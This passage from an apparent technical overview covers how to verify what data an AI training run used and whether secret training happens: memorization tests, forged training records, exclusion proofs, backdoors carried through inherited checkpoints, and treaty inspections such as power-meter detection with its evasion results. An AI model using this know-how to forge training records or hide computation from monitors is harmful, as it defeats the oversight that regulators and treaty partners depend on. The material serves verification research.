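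0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%.

Dividing by 10% gives 55%, an upper estimate of the share that the trainer skipped.

The test needs no gradients, and a sample of 1% of the records is enough. The verifier can therefore test every stretch of the run using about 1.3% of the computation that training took, and fully rerun only the stretches that look suspicious.

Choi and colleagues also make it harder to invent a dataset that fits a finished model. A hash of the whole dataset, combined with a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, determines both the random starting weights and the order of the records, so changing one record changes both. A forger therefore can't design records that push the weights in a chosen direction, because they don't know what the weights will be when each record comes up.

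#### What it caught and missed

Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of cheating on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights that they trained for 18,000 steps. In one case, they joined the records of two separate runs. The later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before the join, and the weights jumped at that point. In another, they filled the gap between two checkpoints with blends of the two. The loss looked normal, but the blends lacked the usual pattern of memorization. Their test could also distinguish honest training from training that skipped 5% of the data.

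A verifier can't test for extra records it doesn't know about. The only sign of them was that the weights moved further than expected, which happened when the researchers secretly added 50% more text of the same kind to one stretch of training, or 5% more from a different source. A stretch contained about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition was about 25 million tokens, about 60 times as many as in the 250 poisoned documents in the later study.

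Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors or small amounts of copyrighted text. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until training is under way.

Later tests confirmed the weakness. Liu and Sharma compared the memorization test with their own system and found that the memorization test couldn't reliably detect added data, whereas rerunning 1% of the steps could. A memorization check also performed poorly in the *OVIG* experiments described earlier.

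### Why exclusion is harder to prove

A trainer can prove that it used a record by opening one entry in the Merkle tree and letting the verifier rerun the step in which the record appears, but to prove that it did *not* use a record, it has to account for the whole run.

Proving that a record is absent from the declared data is easier than proving that the trainer never used it. If the trainer sorts the hashes of its records before building the tree, it can show that a record with the hash 52 is absent by opening two neighboring entries, 47 and 58. As long as the list really is in order, 52 would have to appear between them. But a copy of the record with one extra space would have a different hash, and the list doesn't reveal any training that the trainer left out of it. Training Witnesses can check both inclusion and exclusion because its record is meant to cover every step, but it also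 matches only exact passages.

A loose tolerance can also let a trainer misreport which data it used. Suppose two records have gradients of 1 and 5 for some weight, and two others have gradients of 2 and 4. Both pairs average 3, so a trainer could use the first pair and claim to have used the second. With many weights, the averages will rarely match exactly, but they may be close enough for a lenient verifier. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that after a successful forgery, the same model appears both to have trained and not to have trained on certain examples.

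Outsiders usually have only the finished model. They can use *membership inference* to judge from its outputs whether it was trained on a particular text, for example by checking whether its loss on that text is unusually low. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this evidence is unsound. An accuser would have to show that the test rarely gives false positives, which means trying it on the same model trained without the text. Outsiders can't make that model, and retraining a large one takes too much computation anyway.

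One recommended way to test whether a model was trained on a text is to plant evidence in advance. Suppose an author writes 1,000 random strings, picks one by lot and hides it in a web page. A model that wasn't trained on the page would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting that string better than all the others. The test can prove that the page was in the training data, but a failed test doesn't prove that it was excluded, since the model may have trained on the page and retained too little of it. Reuel and colleagues list verifying exclusion as an open problem, including for works whose license forbids training.

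### Where the first checkpoint came from

Even a complete record of a training run starts with a model that may already have been trained on other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a data trust, an organization that would license data to AI developers and wants to know that they used nothing else. A developer could train a model on its own private data before continuing on the trust's data. Every step of the second run would pass verification, and the record would contain only the trust's data.

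In a relay, the problem carries over from one round to the next. Suppose the trainers have flawless records of how M3 became M4, and so on up to M7, but nobody knows what data went into M3. The records can show that no one used a certain text after M3, but they can't rule out that M7 learned from it through M3. A backdoor in M3 may also survive the later training, even if everyone who did that training was honest.

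A run that starts from random weights is much easier to check. If a public formula generates the weights from a seed, the verifier can regenerate them and compare hashes, and here a match is strong evidence. Choi and colleagues prefer this to the statistical test in Proof-of-Learning, which they consider loose enough for a forger to exploit.

When a run starts from an existing model, the usual remedy is to check whether that model has its own proof, as *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) describes. The chain of proofs should then lead back to random weights. Few public models come with such a proof, so most relays would have to start from a model accepted without proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their proofs for pre-training partly for this reason, arguing that if pre-training can't be verified, nothing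 built on it can be.

### Checking large runs under regulation and treaties

Governments face similar questions about the largest models. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, 10,000 GPUs would take about a month to reach that threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

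An international agreement to limit or pause training would need better evidence. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

A country that breaks a treaty pausing training would probably deny training it had done, whereas a free-rider claims training it hasn't done. Matching hashes could show that a declared model hasn't changed, but the operator might be training a copy of it elsewhere. To rule that out, as with excluded data, the verifier has to account for everything the operator's machines did.

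#### Known data centers

The verifier's main advantage is that frontier training is hard to hide. United Nations (2025) notes that large computing clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, in a brief on verifying frontier AI. Inspectors can visit a data center, guard it and attach instruments to it, but they could not realistically do this with hundreds of home computers.

One such instrument is a power meter. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips work through each step together, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data. When the operator wasn't trying to hide training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of eight ways to hide training, only drastically varying the amount of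 work in each step was effective. At its most extreme, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small training experiments, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same loss.

A power meter can't show what data went into the run. It also wouldn't help much with decentralized training, which has no single building to monitor. At six operations per weight per token, the Covenant run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Ansari considers improvements in distributed training one of the main threats to this kind of oversight.

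#### State-level opponents and secret weights

The verifier is at a disadvantage because its opponent may be a state. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes that both sides are rival states, each working with all its companies. One side wants to train in secret, and the other may use the inspections to steal model weights and business secrets. Neither will trust chips supplied by the other, which is a serious problem for attestation. A summary of *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting of more than 100 researchers, likewise concludes that attestation from inside an opponent's data center is probably not enough by itself against a state.

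The proposed system uses hashes to postpone the disclosure of secrets:

1. Simple devices on the network cables hash the traffic. The verifier receives only signed hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator brings the matching data to an isolated room at the site.
4. Computers supplied by each side repeat the computation there, and the two sides compare the results.
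5. The verifier learns only what the two sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the work matched its description.

This resembles sampled replay in an open project, but without a deposit to deter cheating. Cankaya's draft instead assumes that a state wants to keep its cheating secret, so a single detection could harm it more than the cheating helped. Because one detection can do so much harm, false alarms are dangerous. A mismatch might come from a faulty chip, and an agreement could collapse if one side treated every error as a violation or if the other could excuse any violation as an error. The draft therefore calls for an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches.

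A record of the work doesn't show whether the work was allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) presents a method for hashing everything that enters or leaves a data center, so that an auditor can ask to see any of it later. The paper explicitly does not address which work a treaty should permit or whether the declared work complies. A poisoned dataset would pass through the hashing devices like any other, and the rules would have to specify what to look for in it.

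Few of these tools are ready. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, including proofs of training, are among the least mature, while physical inspection is possible now. David (in Somerville), who describes himself as a non-expert, reaches a similar conclusion in his December 2026 overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification*. He thinks that if countries agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and check on each other with inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would allow the data centers to reopen.
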